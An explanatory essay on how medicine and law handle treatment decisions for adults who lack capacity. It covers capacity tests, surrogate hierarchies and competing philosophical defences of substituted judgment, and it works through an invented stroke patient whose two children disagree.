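# How medicine decides for patients who cannot decide, and what it shows about AI systems inferring a person's wishes

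## When a patient cannot decide: who decides and by what rule

In surrogate decision-making, one person, the surrogate, makes medical decisions for another who cannot make them. Under the rule of informed consent, a doctor in most countries may treat an adult only if that adult understands the proposed treatment and freely agrees to it. An adult who understands the treatment may also refuse it, even if it would save her life. A patient in a coma can neither agree nor refuse, so someone else must choose, sometimes within minutes. Over the past half-century, courts, legislatures and medical associations have worked out who the surrogate should be and what rule the surrogate should follow.

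Under the main rule in the United States, where much of the law and research comes from, the surrogate must make the decision the patient would have made. The surrogate therefore has to infer another person's wishes, often from very little evidence. Researchers have proposed algorithms to help, and designers of AI assistants face a similar problem whenever an assistant acts on a guess about what its user wants.

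### Decision-making capacity

A surrogate's authority normally begins only when the patient lacks decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it must be made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* lists four elements that nearly all theorists accept. The patient must be able to express a choice, understand the facts, appreciate that they apply to her own life, and reason about them. Some people who have had a stroke can think clearly but cannot express a choice, even by blinking. The legal test in England and Wales is similar. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person is unable to decide if she cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, or use or weigh it, or if she cannot communicate her decision by any means.

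Capacity is judged for one decision at one time. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* explain that a person can lack it for one matter and have it for another, and that the loss can be partial, temporary or fluctuating. The commentary to the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), a model statute that American states may adopt, gives examples. A patient may know that she wants her son to decide for her, and so be able to appoint him, without understanding the treatments he will have to choose between. Another patient may be delirious from an infection, and the finding that she lacked capacity lapses once the infection subsides. Delaware and Utah have enacted versions of this act, and Oklahoma followed in May 2026, according to Medical Futility Blog's *Oklahoma Enacts Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2026).

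A clinician, rather than a court, usually judges whether a patient can decide. Under the uniform act, every adult is presumed to have capacity, and a diagnosis alone does not rebut that presumption. A qualified professional must examine the patient in her present condition and record the cause and likely duration of the incapacity; members of her family may not make the finding. If she objects, she keeps her authority to decide unless a second professional confirms the finding, a court rules against her, or she needs prompt treatment to avoid death or serious harm. Even if two professionals agree that she lacks capacity, only a judge can allow doctors to withdraw life-sustaining treatment (treatment without which she would probably die, such as a ventilator or tube feeding) while she is asking to keep it. This caution makes sense because a clinician can do serious wrong either by leaving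 a confused person to harm herself or by taking from a capable one the power to run her own life.

About a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lack capacity when key decisions are needed, according to Funer and Hempeler's *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026). *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment in patients* reported that 52 of 195 patients (26.7%) on one set of acute medical wards could not consent. Most were clear cases, as 38 of the 52 were unconscious, unable to communicate, or too impaired to recall their own name or date of birth. Phillips and Wendler's *Clarifying substituted judgement* (2014) cites a study in which 47% of adults over 65 needed a surrogate within 48 hours of entering hospital. *Unpacking the ‘black box of horrendousness’*, a study of clinical trials with adults who cannot consent, estimates that 90% of people in critical care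 and around 70% in care homes lack capacity.

People most often guess wrongly about the capacity of psychiatric patients. Funer and Hempeler cite averages of 40% to 45% for the share of patients on psychiatric wards who lack capacity for treatment decisions, while a review covered in *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* gives a median of 29%. The studies use quite different methods, but on either figure most of these patients can decide about their own treatment.

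### Emergencies and presumed consent

Irene, an invented patient, is a 72-year-old widow. A neighbour finds her collapsed on the kitchen floor after a major stroke. She stops breathing properly on the way to hospital, and the emergency doctors put a tube down her throat and connect her to a ventilator. They don't ask permission because nobody there can give it.

Doctors may lawfully treat a patient in urgent danger on presumed consent, the assumption that she would agree if she could speak. Lawyers and hospitals often call this "implied consent". The Loma Linda University Medical Center's policy, *Emergency Treatment When Consent Is Unobtainable* (2019), is typical. It bars treatment without consent from the patient or someone with legal authority to act for her, unless the clinician reasonably believes that a procedure cannot wait. The uniform act leaves these older common-law rules in place,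 and its commentary notes that in such emergencies doctors may not need to establish incapacity first.

Presumed consent rests on a guess about people in general and requires no knowledge of Irene. The guess is tolerable because wrongly withholding treatment is much worse than wrongly giving it. Doctors can later withdraw a ventilator she would not have wanted, but they cannot reverse her death. The presumption no longer applies if the doctors know she has refused the treatment, and it weakens once there is time to find someone who can speak for her.

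By the sixth day, Irene is still unconscious. Her doctors expect that, with a surgical airway in her neck and a feeding tube, she would probably survive, most likely in a nursing home, paralysed on one side and with little or no speech. They see a small chance of a better recovery. Without the ventilator she will die. She has no advance directive, a document in which a person, while still capable of deciding, states treatment wishes, names a surrogate, or both. Her daughter, Claire, thinks the doctors should stop treatment, but her son, Martin, thinks they should continue.

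Claire and Martin have only a handful of remarks to go on. Some years ago, after visiting a friend with advanced dementia, Irene told Claire in the car, "Don't let me end up like that." At 65 she went through a hard course of chemotherapy that several friends had urged her to give up, and she later told Martin how glad she was that she hadn't listened to them. When her family doctor once brought up a directive, she laughed and said the children would sort it out.

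### How someone becomes the surrogate

Had Irene signed a power of attorney for health care, the person she named in it would now decide. The uniform act uses the word "agent" for a surrogate whom the patient has appointed in this way. If there is no agent, and no court has appointed a guardian with power over health care, the law supplies a "default surrogate" from a ranked list. An adult whom the patient has identified less formally, even aloud, comes first. After that the order runs:

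- her spouse or domestic partner, unless they have separated or one has filed for divorce;
- an adult child or a parent;
- a partner who has lived with her as a couple for at least a year;
- an adult sibling;
- an adult grandchild or a grandparent;
- someone who has routinely helped her to make decisions over the past six months;
- a stepchild whom she helped to raise and still sees;
- any other adult who has shown special care for her and knows her values.

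A default surrogate needs no court's approval, which is much of the reason for having a list. In a minority of states, the doctor instead has wide discretion to choose among the candidates. The commission rejected that model, partly because a surrogate serves as a check on the medical team, and a doctor could choose whichever relative agreed with him. It also drew on research in which most Americans chose close relatives to decide for them, with a spouse the most common first choice and a child the most common second. The commission concedes that the ranking will suit some families badly. Not every state ranks relatives. When the American Geriatrics Society set out its policy in *AGS Position Statement* (Farrell, Widera and colleagues, 2017), seven states had no surrogate consent law, and some others asked for consensus among the relatives.

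The third kind of surrogate is a guardian appointed by a judge. This route is slower than the other two, and families mostly turn to it when those fail.

Whoever decides for the patient must put her wishes and interests ahead of their own. Under the uniform act, neither an agent nor a default surrogate can agree to her admission to a psychiatric facility unless she authorised it in a written directive. A patient who has lost capacity can still veto a default surrogate. If she makes it plain that she does not want her sister deciding for her, her sister cannot serve, even if the patient is confused about everything else.

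For Irene the list yields two people of equal rank. If members of a class disagree, the act settles the matter by majority vote, counting only those whom the doctor reasonably believes to be carrying out their duties. If the class splits evenly, the doctor must look for members who have not yet given a view. Irene has no other children and her parents are dead, so no one else can break a tie. The decision then passes to other state law on patients without capacity, which will usually mean a petition to a court for a guardian. Utah's version, the Utah Code's *Disagreement among default surrogates* (2025), has been in force since 1 January 2026 and leads to the same result.

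Hospitals generally try other ways to settle a case before going to court. The American Medical Association's *Decisions for adult patients who lack capacity*, part of its code of ethics, advises doctors to consult an ethics committee, a hospital panel that reviews hard cases, when they cannot resolve a dispute over treatment. It gives the same advice when a surrogate's choice is clearly not what the patient would have decided, or mainly serves the interests of someone other than the patient.

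### Patients who have nobody

Farrell and colleagues call people "unbefriended" if they lack capacity, have no directive that covers the decision, and have no relative, friend or legal surrogate to help make it. In the figures they cite, 16% of patients admitted to intensive care had neither capacity nor a surrogate for their entire stay, as did one in four of those who died there. In long-term care the share is about 3% to 4%.

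States and hospitals have improvised their own procedures. A court can appoint a public guardian, but the process takes time and money, and some states bar public guardians from agreeing to a do-not-resuscitate order, so the patient stays on full treatment by default. Arkansas lets the attending doctor decide in consultation with the hospital's ethics officials. The Utah Legislature's *Health Care Decisions Act Amendments* (2025) allowed a health care provider to act as surrogate in limited circumstances. The Veterans Administration, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, lets its doctors make some decisions but requires stricter procedures for higher-stakes ones, and an interdisciplinary committee can review a proposal to withdraw life-sustaining treatment.

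A programme in Indianapolis trained volunteers to serve as guardians, usually for one patient at a time, under a lawyer's supervision. Of its first 50 patients, three regained capacity, and their guardianships ended. Another 15 died during the study period, all with a do-not-resuscitate order and all but one with a recorded plan of care aimed at comfort. So volunteers can make decisions that some public guardians legally cannot. These counts cannot show whether the 15 patients would have made the same choices as their guardians.

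The Geriatrics Society advises that a team, not a single clinician, should weigh the evidence about such a patient. A doctor deciding alone may understand the prognosis better than anyone, but does not have to justify the choice to anyone outside the medical team.

### The order of standards

Funer and Hempeler describe a widely accepted sequence for surrogates to follow. The surrogate first looks for treatment wishes that the patient expressed while capable, ideally in an advance directive or a conversation about future care. If there are none, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, making the decision the patient would have made if able, based on the patient's values, past choices and statements on related subjects. If the patient never had capacity, or nobody knows anything useful about her, the surrogate turns to best interests and chooses what a reasonable person in her situation would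 think benefits her most.

A recorded wish should come first for two reasons. The first is that a directive records a preference the patient actually formed, while everything further down the order involves inference. The second concerns authority, and Funer and Hempeler take it from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who held that a directive is "*performative*, not merely evidentiary", meaning that the patient makes a decision by writing it, much as she does by signing a consent form. If they are right, a surrogate who suspects that the document misstates the patient's real preferences has far less room to set it aside than if it were one piece of evidence among several.

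Some texts divide the steps differently. The Medical Association's opinion and the uniform act both use two steps, and the first covers the directive along with the patient's other known wishes and values. English law differs more, because it bases the whole decision on the patient's best interests, which include the patient's past wishes, although a valid advance refusal of treatment binds the doctors.

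The first step settles little for most patients. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) points out that most people never write a directive. The directives that do exist often don't fit the situation. Even in the last step, when judging best interests, a surrogate under the uniform act must give primary weight to what the patient is communicating now, in words or otherwise, including pain during a treatment or visible pleasure in an activity. The surrogate must also consider whatever is known of the patient's values, and the risks and benefits of the treatment.

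Irene is not communicating, and she left no instruction about ventilators, so the rule for her children is substituted judgment. The Medical Association's list of relevant evidence includes her views on how life should be lived and her attitudes to sickness and suffering. Her remark in the car is evidence of that kind, but she made it after visiting a friend who no longer knew her own family, and Irene might well know hers if she woke. The chemotherapy shows that she would put up with a great deal for a chance of recovery, but her doctors now think she is unlikely to get better. Her joke to the family doctor is evidence only about who should decide, and it gives Claire and Martin equal standing.

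## What substituted judgment asks, and how informed the imagined patient should be

Claire and Martin have to make the decision their mother, Irene, would have made. English judges developed this rule two centuries ago for disputes about money, and American judges later applied it to medical care. The rule does not specify what the family should assume about Irene when they imagine her deciding.

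### From property to medicine

In early nineteenth-century England, courts looked after the property of people who had lost the ability to manage it, whom the law called lunatics. As Phillips and Wendler explain, a court could spend such a person's money only in ways that benefited him. This protected him from greedy relatives, but it also prevented the court from helping needy ones whom he would gladly have helped. In *Ex parte Whitbread* (1816), the court decided to act as nearly as possible as the owner would have acted, from the same motives, which allowed it to make gifts to people he had no legal duty to support.

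Broström (2007), in *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, calls this a legal fiction, and the courts applied it unevenly. Sometimes they asked what "any reasonable lunatic" would have given, and at other times what this particular man would have given if he had been of sound mind. The second question required real evidence about him and left less room for abuse. Judges then extended the fiction to people who had never had capacity, for whom no such evidence could exist, and eventually to organ donation, sterilisation and medical treatment. In *Strunk v. Strunk* (1969), a Kentucky court let surgeons take a kidney from a man without capacity. The judges reasoned that he and the recipient would both benefit, and so presumed that he would have agreed.

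In 1976 a New Jersey court let the father of Karen Ann Quinlan, an unconscious young woman on a respirator, judge whether she would have wanted it removed. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court explained in more detail what such a judgment requires in *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977). Joseph Saikewicz was 67, could not speak, and had lived in state institutions since 1923. In April 1976 doctors found that he had acute leukaemia. Chemotherapy offered a 30% to 40% chance of a remission, which would probably last between two and 13 months. Without treatment he would die within weeks or months, most likely without pain. Most patients who can choose take the chemotherapy. The trial judge ordered doctors not to give it, the higher court agreed, and Saikewicz died that September.

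The judges did not think that what most patients choose settled the matter, because those patients know why they are suffering, and hope makes it bearable. Saikewicz would have gone through pain, and perhaps physical restraint, without knowing why. So the court held that the decision should be the one the patient would make if competent, but "taking into account the present and future incompetency of the individual". The imagined Saikewicz is therefore competent but knows that the real Saikewicz is not. Nothing in the real Saikewicz's life could show what such a man would choose, and the court relied mainly on what the treatment would have been like for him.

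Massachusetts hospitals still routinely ask judges for "substituted judgment" orders when they want authority to give antipsychotic drugs. *Guardianship of M.Z.*, from the state's Supreme Judicial Court, concerns one such request that a lower court denied.

### The literal reading

The rule contains a counterfactual claim that if the patient had capacity, she would choose this treatment. Critics whom Phillips and Wendler discuss read this literally. If Irene had capacity today, she presumably would not have had the stroke. She would be healthy and would turn down a ventilator, but nobody thinks that this is a reason to switch hers off.

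Philosophers often analyse counterfactuals using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. *A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* recounts an exchange that applies this analysis to substituted judgment. Edward Wierenga argued in 1983 that the rule directs the surrogate to the closest possible world in which the patient is able to consent. In many cases, he argued, she would not consent to the treatment there, because she would not have the incapacity that led the surrogate to decide for her. Deborah Barnbaum replied in 1999 that the surrogate should instead ask whether the patient in that world would agree to what the doctors propose to do in the actual one. On her version, a healthy Irene considers how doctors should treat the Irene who has had the stroke. The Massachusetts judges had taken a similar approach by having the imagined patient consider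 his own incapacity.

Johansson and Broström (2011), in *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making*, accept that a repair of this kind may solve the logical problem, but object that its supporters have thought too little about the moral purpose of following a hypothetical decision. On a practical level, Barnbaum's version makes clear what the imagined patient is deciding about, but a surrogate still has to know what that patient is like.

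### Three versions of Irene

In *What the patient would have decided*, Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007) argued that the rule of substituted judgment, as usually worded, is "indeterminate in content". It specifies only that the imagined patient is competent. It leaves open how competent she is, what she believes, what mood she is in and what is going on around her as she decides. They call these the decision conditions, and a change in any of them could change the decision. There may therefore be no single answer to know, which is a deeper difficulty than the one people usually raise when they first hear about substituted judgment, that nobody can know what the patient would have decided.

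Suppose that Claire and Martin agree on every fact about their mother, Irene. They agree that she had been in low spirits and easily tired in the months before the stroke, and that nearly everything she knew about severe brain damage came from visits to her friend with dementia.

One candidate is Irene when she last had capacity, on the morning of the stroke. Someone describes the ventilator and the nursing home to her and wants an answer within minutes. She pictures her friend and refuses. Another candidate is Irene at her best, which Martin would say was at 65, when she was halfway through chemotherapy and enjoying proving the pessimists wrong. She hears of a small chance of a better recovery and accepts the surgical airway and the feeding tube.

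A surrogate might instead idealise the conditions and imagine an Irene who is calm, has plenty of time, and understands everything the doctors could tell her. This Irene learns that a stroke can take away a person's speech but leave them able to recognise their children, and that the doctors can stop the ventilator later. She might well ask them to continue for a few more weeks and then stop if she has not improved.

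So Claire may be right about Irene as she was that morning, and Martin about Irene as she was seven years before. More evidence about their mother would not settle the argument, because they would still have to choose whether to follow the earlier or the later Irene.

Each way of choosing which version of the patient to imagine has a drawback. Many patients lose capacity gradually, so the last moment when they could decide was also one of their worst. Using a patient's best years seems fairer, but her choices then also reflected circumstances that have since passed. A surrogate could look for the decision most characteristic of the patient over her whole life. Broström and colleagues tested that idea on a man who had been mildly depressed for most of his life, and concluded that he would probably have drifted without deciding anything. The idealised patient has good judgment but never existed,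 which is awkward for anyone who thinks the rule is meant to let the patient govern her own life.

*A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* tries to avoid the choice. Its example is Phil, a retired philosopher who cared above all about his family and the life of the mind. Late in life he became so anxious that even minor decisions frightened him, and then a stroke left him permanently unconscious on a respirator. The younger Phil would probably have wanted the respirator stopped, but the older Phil would probably have left it running because he could not have faced the decision. The paper proposes that his daughter should consider what she would decide if she held his values. She does the reasoning herself, so she doesn't need to reconstruct how he would have reasoned at any particular age, and values change more slowly than moods or preferences.

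This proposal works well for Phil, whose values are clear and whose only obstacle was anxiety. It helps less with Irene, whose children disagree partly about what she valued. It also implicitly assumes how calm and informed the imagined patient should be. Phil's daughter reasons in her own state of mind and with the prognosis the doctors have given her, so in effect she applies Phil's values with her own calm and information.

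*Some comments on the substituted judgement standard* (2010) proposes that the surrogate infer what the patient actually thought about decisions at the end of life, rather than what she would have decided. This requires no imagined patient, provided that the real one had thought about the matter. That condition may not hold for Irene, who had never thought about ventilators as far as her children know.

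### How information changes wishes

Most people do not understand the treatments in question, so an informed Irene might choose differently from an uninformed one. Surrogates therefore can't ignore the difference. In a survey of 75 outpatients aged 65 or over, only 7% had an accurate idea of cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the emergency attempt to restart a stopped heart, before the interviewers described it. Several other surveys found that older people overestimate their chance of surviving CPR by 200% or more.

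For *The influence of the probability of survival on patients' preferences* (1994), Murphy and colleagues interviewed 287 patients of one geriatric practice in Denver, with an average age of 77, to measure how learning the real odds of survival changed their wish for CPR. When the patients imagined that their hearts had stopped during an acute illness, 41% said they would want CPR. After the interviewers told them that between 10% and 17% of such patients survive to leave hospital, 22% wanted it, including 6% of those aged 86 or older. When the patients imagined a chronic illness that would kill them within a year, 11% wanted CPR at first, and 5% still did after learning that the chance of survival was between zero and 5%.

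In the acute case, at least 19 in 100 people changed their answer, nearly half of those who had wanted CPR. A relative who had predicted "yes" for one of them would have been right at the start of the interview and wrong by the end. The patients all came from one practice and were answering about an imagined emergency. An interviewer who quotes a low survival rate may also seem to be recommending refusal. But the figures were accurate, and a doctor seeking consent would have had to give them.

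*Choices of seriously ill patients about cardiopulmonary resuscitation* reports that whether patients wanted CPR was associated with their own view of their prognosis and with the hospital they were in, after adjustment for how ill they were. The link with patients' view of their prognosis is only a correlation, and some may be hopeful because they are determined to go on. The hospital finding supports Broström and colleagues' suspicion that the surroundings, as well as the person, help to determine the answer.

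Mistaken odds are also easier to correct than mistaken ideas about what a life would be like. Peter Ubel and colleagues argued in 2005 that healthy people generally underestimate how well people with disabilities and serious illnesses say they are doing, partly because the healthy do not foresee how far they would adapt. Irene was healthy on the morning of her stroke, so she could have had the prognosis right and still been badly wrong about life in a wheelchair with little speech. Some people do find such a life unbearable, so correcting her might not have changed her answer.

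The wording of correct facts can change what people choose. People are more willing to accept an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than one described as having a 10% death rate, though the odds are the same. Advance directives and decision aids (leaflets, videos and programs that set out a patient's options) are designed on the assumption that patients are rational actors who will choose appropriately once they have the relevant information. Fischhoff and Barnato (2019) criticise this assumption in *Value Awareness*. They review the obstacles to such choices and propose that the goal should instead be for patients to become aware of their own values. Their criticism also applies to the idealised Irene. Two surrogates could each imagine her fully informed and reach different answers, because one imagines a doctor describing her chance of survival and the other imagines a doctor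 describing her chance of dying.

### The predicted choice and the informed choice

A surrogate can try to predict the decision the patient would really have made, including any mistakes, or try to work out the patient's informed wishes, meaning what the patient would want if they understood the relevant facts.

The case for informed wishes is strongest where the mistake is clearly about facts. Phillips and Wendler imagine an unconscious patient who was always bad at judging probabilities. A surrogate who knows he would have misunderstood the risks can respect him without deciding on the basis of the same misunderstanding. In *Matter of Guardianship of Roe* (1981), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court left room for a similar correction. It would give great weight to a preference that a person had expressed while presumably competent, unless the judge found that on reflection she would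 no longer act on it in her changed circumstances. Broström goes further and argues that the surrogate should imagine a patient who is fully informed, has thought the matter through, and is not unduly influenced by other people's opinions. If he is right, a surrogate whose answer differs from what the patient once told an interviewer has not necessarily made a mistake.

This view is dangerous because a surrogate can use it to overrule almost anything the patient said. Martin could say of every remark his mother made that she would have thought differently if she had understood, when by "understood" he may just mean "agreed with me". Capable patients are also allowed to refuse treatment for bad reasons, even superstition, once they understand the odds. If Irene's surrogate can correct her superstitions as well as her factual mistakes, Irene has less authority over her own body when unconscious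 than she had when awake.

Ordinary informed consent suggests where to draw the line. A doctor who proposes a treatment to a capable patient must explain it and correct any serious misunderstanding before accepting her answer, but he may not try to improve her values, her temperament or her attitude to risk. A surrogate could likewise imagine the patient knowing the facts that a good doctor would have explained, but otherwise having the character she really had. On this approach, the first answers in Denver, the 41%, are a poor guide to what those patients would have decided in a real consultation, and the second answers are a better one.

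Hard cases remain, because things other than ignorance can also distort a decision. Phillips and Wendler describe a patient who always avoided injections and who now, unable to decide, needs intravenous antibiotics. He would have refused them. Explaining the drug's benefits might not have reduced his fear, so he might have refused even if well informed. Phillips and Wendler think his surrogate has to know why he avoided needles, because they read substituted judgment as promoting the kind of life the patient valued, and he may or may not have valued a life without needles.

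Informed wishes are also much harder to check than predictions. A researcher can test a daughter's prediction by asking her mother the same question. To test a daughter's account of her mother's informed wishes, the researcher would first have to inform the mother, as the Denver interviewers did, and hardly anyone informs their own parents this way. Claire knows what Irene said in the car, but not whether Irene would have repeated it after a doctor told her that, unlike her friend, she would probably still recognise her children.

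## Why a choice the patient never made should count

Suppose Claire knew exactly what her mother, Irene, would have told a doctor who had explained the prognosis properly. Claire would still need a reason to act on the answer. The usual reason is autonomy, a person's right to run her own life, which is also why a doctor needs a capable patient's consent. Defenders of substituted judgment think it extends that right to people who can no longer exercise it. Several philosophers think it cannot, because Irene never made the decision her children would be carrying out.

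### The autonomy objection

A surgeon who operates on a capable patient without asking her wrongs her, even if he is sure she would agree and is right. Her right covers the decisions she makes, and his guess is not one of them. Buchanan and Brock, whom Funer and Hempeler quote, describe a capable patient's informed choice as "an act of will, not the mere expression of a preference". Phillips and Wendler report the objection that respect for autonomy gives doctors no reason to treat capable patients according to decisions they would have made but never did. It is hard to see why the same kind of guess should gain authority once the patient falls unconscious.

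Broström and Johansson (2007), in *Extending autonomy by substituting judgment*, argued that the reasons philosophers most often give for letting people make their own choices do not seem to apply to a merely hypothetical choice. One reason is that people develop by making decisions and living with them, but a good guess by Claire will not help Irene develop. Another is that people tend to know their own interests better than anyone else does, but if Claire decides, she has to rely on her own knowledge of Irene's interests.

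Phillips and Wendler accept part of the objection. In their example, a car crash has left a man unconscious, and he has given no instructions. One part of autonomy is liberty, which other people respect by not interfering. Paramedics who cared only about not interfering would leave him at the scene, and hospital staff would leave him on a trolley in the corridor. Leaving him alone would not respect his liberty, because he cannot direct his own care whatever they do. So a surrogate needs some reason other than liberty to consult his wishes.

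Some critics think medicine should stop defending substituted judgment in terms of autonomy. Phillips and Wendler quote the physicians Torke, Alexander and Lantos, who called substituted judgment "complicated guesswork" and suggested two replacements. One is a best interests standard based on community norms. The other uses the patient's life story, and attends to her dignity and individuality instead of her autonomy. The physicians' case rests largely on evidence that relatives predict patients' wishes badly. Better predictions would solve that problem, but even a perfect prediction would not answer the objection about autonomy. Using her life story also needs a defence, because a surrogate who studies Irene's past still has to know why an unconscious woman's treatment should depend on it.

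Phillips and Wendler give one reason not to drop a patient's values altogether. A woman with Alzheimer's disease gradually loses her grasp of probabilities until, one day, she no longer has the capacity to decide. The day before, her doctors would have followed her decision even if her family strongly objected. It would be odd if the family's preferences could replace her values the next day. Her loss of capacity is an important change, but it explains only why her word no longer settles the matter, and she may still have cared about the same things as before.

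### Continuing the life the patient led

Brudney (2009), in *Beyond Autonomy and Best Interests*, agreed that the question "What would the patient choose?" has nothing to do with self-determination. He thought the question still had moral force because of authenticity, which he defined as "the capacity to be a particular self, a distinctive individual". Sim and Wrigley (2026), in *Proxy consent to clinical research participation*, explain that a choice happens at a particular moment, whereas authenticity extends over a life. Irene spent 72 years becoming a particular woman, and her treatment can fit that life or clash with it. A surrogate who follows Brudney therefore considers what Irene would want done, given who she was, and need not reconstruct a decision at any one moment.

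This defence gives the patient's wishes less weight than autonomy would. A family cannot overrule a capable patient who refuses treatment, but if she is unconscious, Brudney treats her predicted refusal as one consideration alongside her best interests and her family's interests, either of which might outweigh it. He also allows that a patient's authentic way of deciding may involve false beliefs and poor reasoning, in which case her best interests might be the better guide.

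Phillips and Wendler test the idea on a man who loved his family but often lost his temper under the stress of medical decisions. He would get angry with them over minor things and decide without regard to their interests. Afterwards he always apologised and wished that his anger had not got the better of him. If his surrogate should continue the life he actually led, she ought to ignore his family's interests now, as he would have done. This seems wrong, and she would reach the same result by making exactly the decision he would have made.

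Brudney later explained that by authenticity he meant the fit between a patient's life and the values the patient holds at the time, rather than continuity with the past. On that understanding, the man's outbursts departed from his authentic life, so the example counts mainly against the literal rule.

### Following the life the patient endorsed

Phillips and Wendler base the surrogate's decision on the life the patient valued for himself, whether or not he managed to live it. On their "endorsed life" view, the surrogate picks the treatment that best promotes that life, including the influence he wanted to have on other people. For the needle-averse patient who needs antibiotics, the decision depends on why he refused injections. If he held a religious belief that injections violate something sacred, he valued a life without them, and his surrogate has a strong moral reason to refuse. But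 if he was afraid, thought the fear baseless, and regretted that he could never overcome it, his past refusals give the surrogate no reason to refuse now.

Many people who avoid needles fit neither description, because they dislike injections but have never asked themselves whether the dislike is reasonable. The endorsed life view gives a less definite answer for them, and a surrogate would have to consider what else they cared about, such as getting well.

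This view partly avoids the autonomy objection because it relies on values the patient actually held while he was capable, which can be learned without imagining a decision. Phillips and Wendler say that following those values gives him a kind of indirect control over his care. They add that the practice reassures people who can still decide, and makes it harder for relatives and institutions to do whatever suits them. Reassurance is a good reason, but it would support any rule that capable people wanted, including one that left everything to their families.

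The endorsed life view also lets the family's interests count when the patient would have wanted them to. A woman might have been willing to have her ventilator removed but unwilling to let her daughter live with the guilt of ordering it. Under the literal rule the daughter should have it removed, but on the endorsed life view she may keep her mother on it if sparing her children that kind of guilt was part of the life her mother valued.

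Phillips and Wendler accept that a person's values often don't single out one option. Nobody needs to know which socks an unconscious man would have chosen, and they think surrogates may be relieved to learn that several treatments could be equally faithful to the patient. *A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* treats this as a defect, because it leaves surrogates without help when two values the patient endorsed conflict. Irene valued fighting for a chance of recovery, and she also seems to have valued not ending up like her friend. Under the mixed standard, Claire would imagine holding both values and then weigh them using her own judgment.

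The moral defence of the mixed standard draws on the philosopher Gary Watson, who separated what a person values from what moves her to act. In one of his examples, an exhausted mother feels an urge to drown her screaming baby, though nothing she values favours it. A person acts freely when her values and her motives agree. An unconscious patient cannot act on her values, so the surrogate acts on them for her. The paper calls the result at best "jointly autonomous" and concedes that this is less than the patient's own autonomy. It argues that people care about autonomy mainly because they want to live by what they value, and only secondarily because they want freedom from interference. Anyone who thinks the surgeon with the lucky guess did something seriously wrong has reason to doubt that ranking. The standard would not settle the family's dispute either, because Claire and Martin could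 start from the same two values and weigh them differently.

The law professor Rebecca Dresser and the philosopher Ho Mun Chan doubted that the endorsed life view changes much. Dresser expected surrogates and clinicians to respond to roughly the same concerns whichever interpretation they adopted. In *Clarifying and defending the endorsed life approach to surrogate decision-making*, Phillips and Wendler (2015) replied that their view does not always require a surrogate to ask what the patient would decide. Both sides could be right, because what a person would choose is in most cases good evidence of what she valued. The two views give different answers only when she would have chosen against her own values.

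### Substituted interests

In Sulmasy and Snyder's 2010 substituted interests model, the surrogate describes the patient's values, relationships and known wishes, and the doctor describes the patient's condition and prognosis. Together they judge what would be good for this particular person. Sulmasy told Medical Ethics Advisor, in *Surrogate model focuses on substituted interests*, that clinicians often go straight to asking what the patient would have wanted, which nobody can know very well. Families know much better what kind of person the patient is.

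He also thinks that doctors who hand over the whole decision leave relatives feeling "abandoned to their own autonomy", and that a recommendation helps. Under this model an advance directive is a guide, and patients can state in it how strictly others should follow it. The paper acknowledges that the model could bring back medical paternalism. The doctor in Irene's case would have a say in what counts as good for her, and might value a long life more than she did.

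Phillips and Wendler illustrate this worry with a Jehovah's Witness, a member of a Christian denomination that rejects blood transfusions, who very much wanted to live without ever receiving blood. On the endorsed life view, he should not get any. They argue that under substituted interests his surrogate would have to weigh the harm of the transfusion against the years it might give him, and so might accept blood if he were young and refuse it if he were old. Sulmasy and Snyder objected that Phillips and Wendler had misrepresented them and that the two views hardly differ. The views differ in this case only if a longer life can be good for the man in a way not reflected in his own values. His surrogate would then have a reason to consent to the transfusion under substituted interests, but not under the endorsed life view.

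### Deciding as an act of love

The accounts so far base the reason for following the patient's wishes on the patient herself, but Toomey, in *Love and Liberalism in Surrogate Decision-Making*, bases it on the surrogate's relationship with her. He starts with a person in a brief psychotic episode, who will recover and have to live with what others decided in the meantime. In his account, to love someone is to know deeply who they are and to care that their life goes on as they want it to. A surrogate who decides as the patient would have decided puts her where she would have been had she never lost capacity, and so acts out of love. The autonomy objection has little force against this account because Toomey does not claim that the patient is exercising any power of choice.

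Dementia is a harder case because the person may never return. Toomey gives three arguments for why the law may still treat every incapacity as temporary. First, medicine remains uncertain about brain disorders, and he assumes that mistaking a person for a non-person is worse than the reverse. Second, the surrogate's love for the patient is part of the surrogate's own identity, which the law may want to protect. Third, many people believe in a soul that no disease can destroy. The law can adopt their belief as a default, and anyone who disagrees can sign a power of attorney. The third argument justifies a legal presumption, but it gives Claire no reason of her own to treat her mother's incapacity as temporary if she thinks her mother is gone for good.

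Even if a patient recovers, the surrogate may never learn whether she decided correctly. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that illness may change a patient, so what she says after recovering may differ from what she would have said before. Toomey's account also depends on love between surrogate and patient. It helps explain why the law ranks close relatives ahead of acquaintances, but it does much less to explain the authority of a court-appointed guardian who first met the patient in a hospital bed, or of an estranged son whose place in the ranking comes only from kinship.

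### How much the answer should count

In 2025 Brudney argued, in "Substituted Judgment and The Paradigm Case Mistake", that the weight of a predicted choice varies from patient to patient. Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025), in *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, an editorial published with the article, set out his four "axes of authenticity":

- diachronic unity, or how well the patient's values hold together over time;
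- synchronic unity, or how well they fit together at one time;
- how far the patient has reflected on them and affirmed them;
- how committed the patient is to them.

Brudney compares two Jehovah's Witnesses who need blood and cannot speak. One has been devout for many years. The other converted recently, is not particularly devout, and has belonged to several faiths. Each would refuse the transfusion, so under the usual rule neither should receive it. Brudney thinks the predicted refusal nearly settles the matter for the devout patient but may carry relatively little weight for the recent convert.

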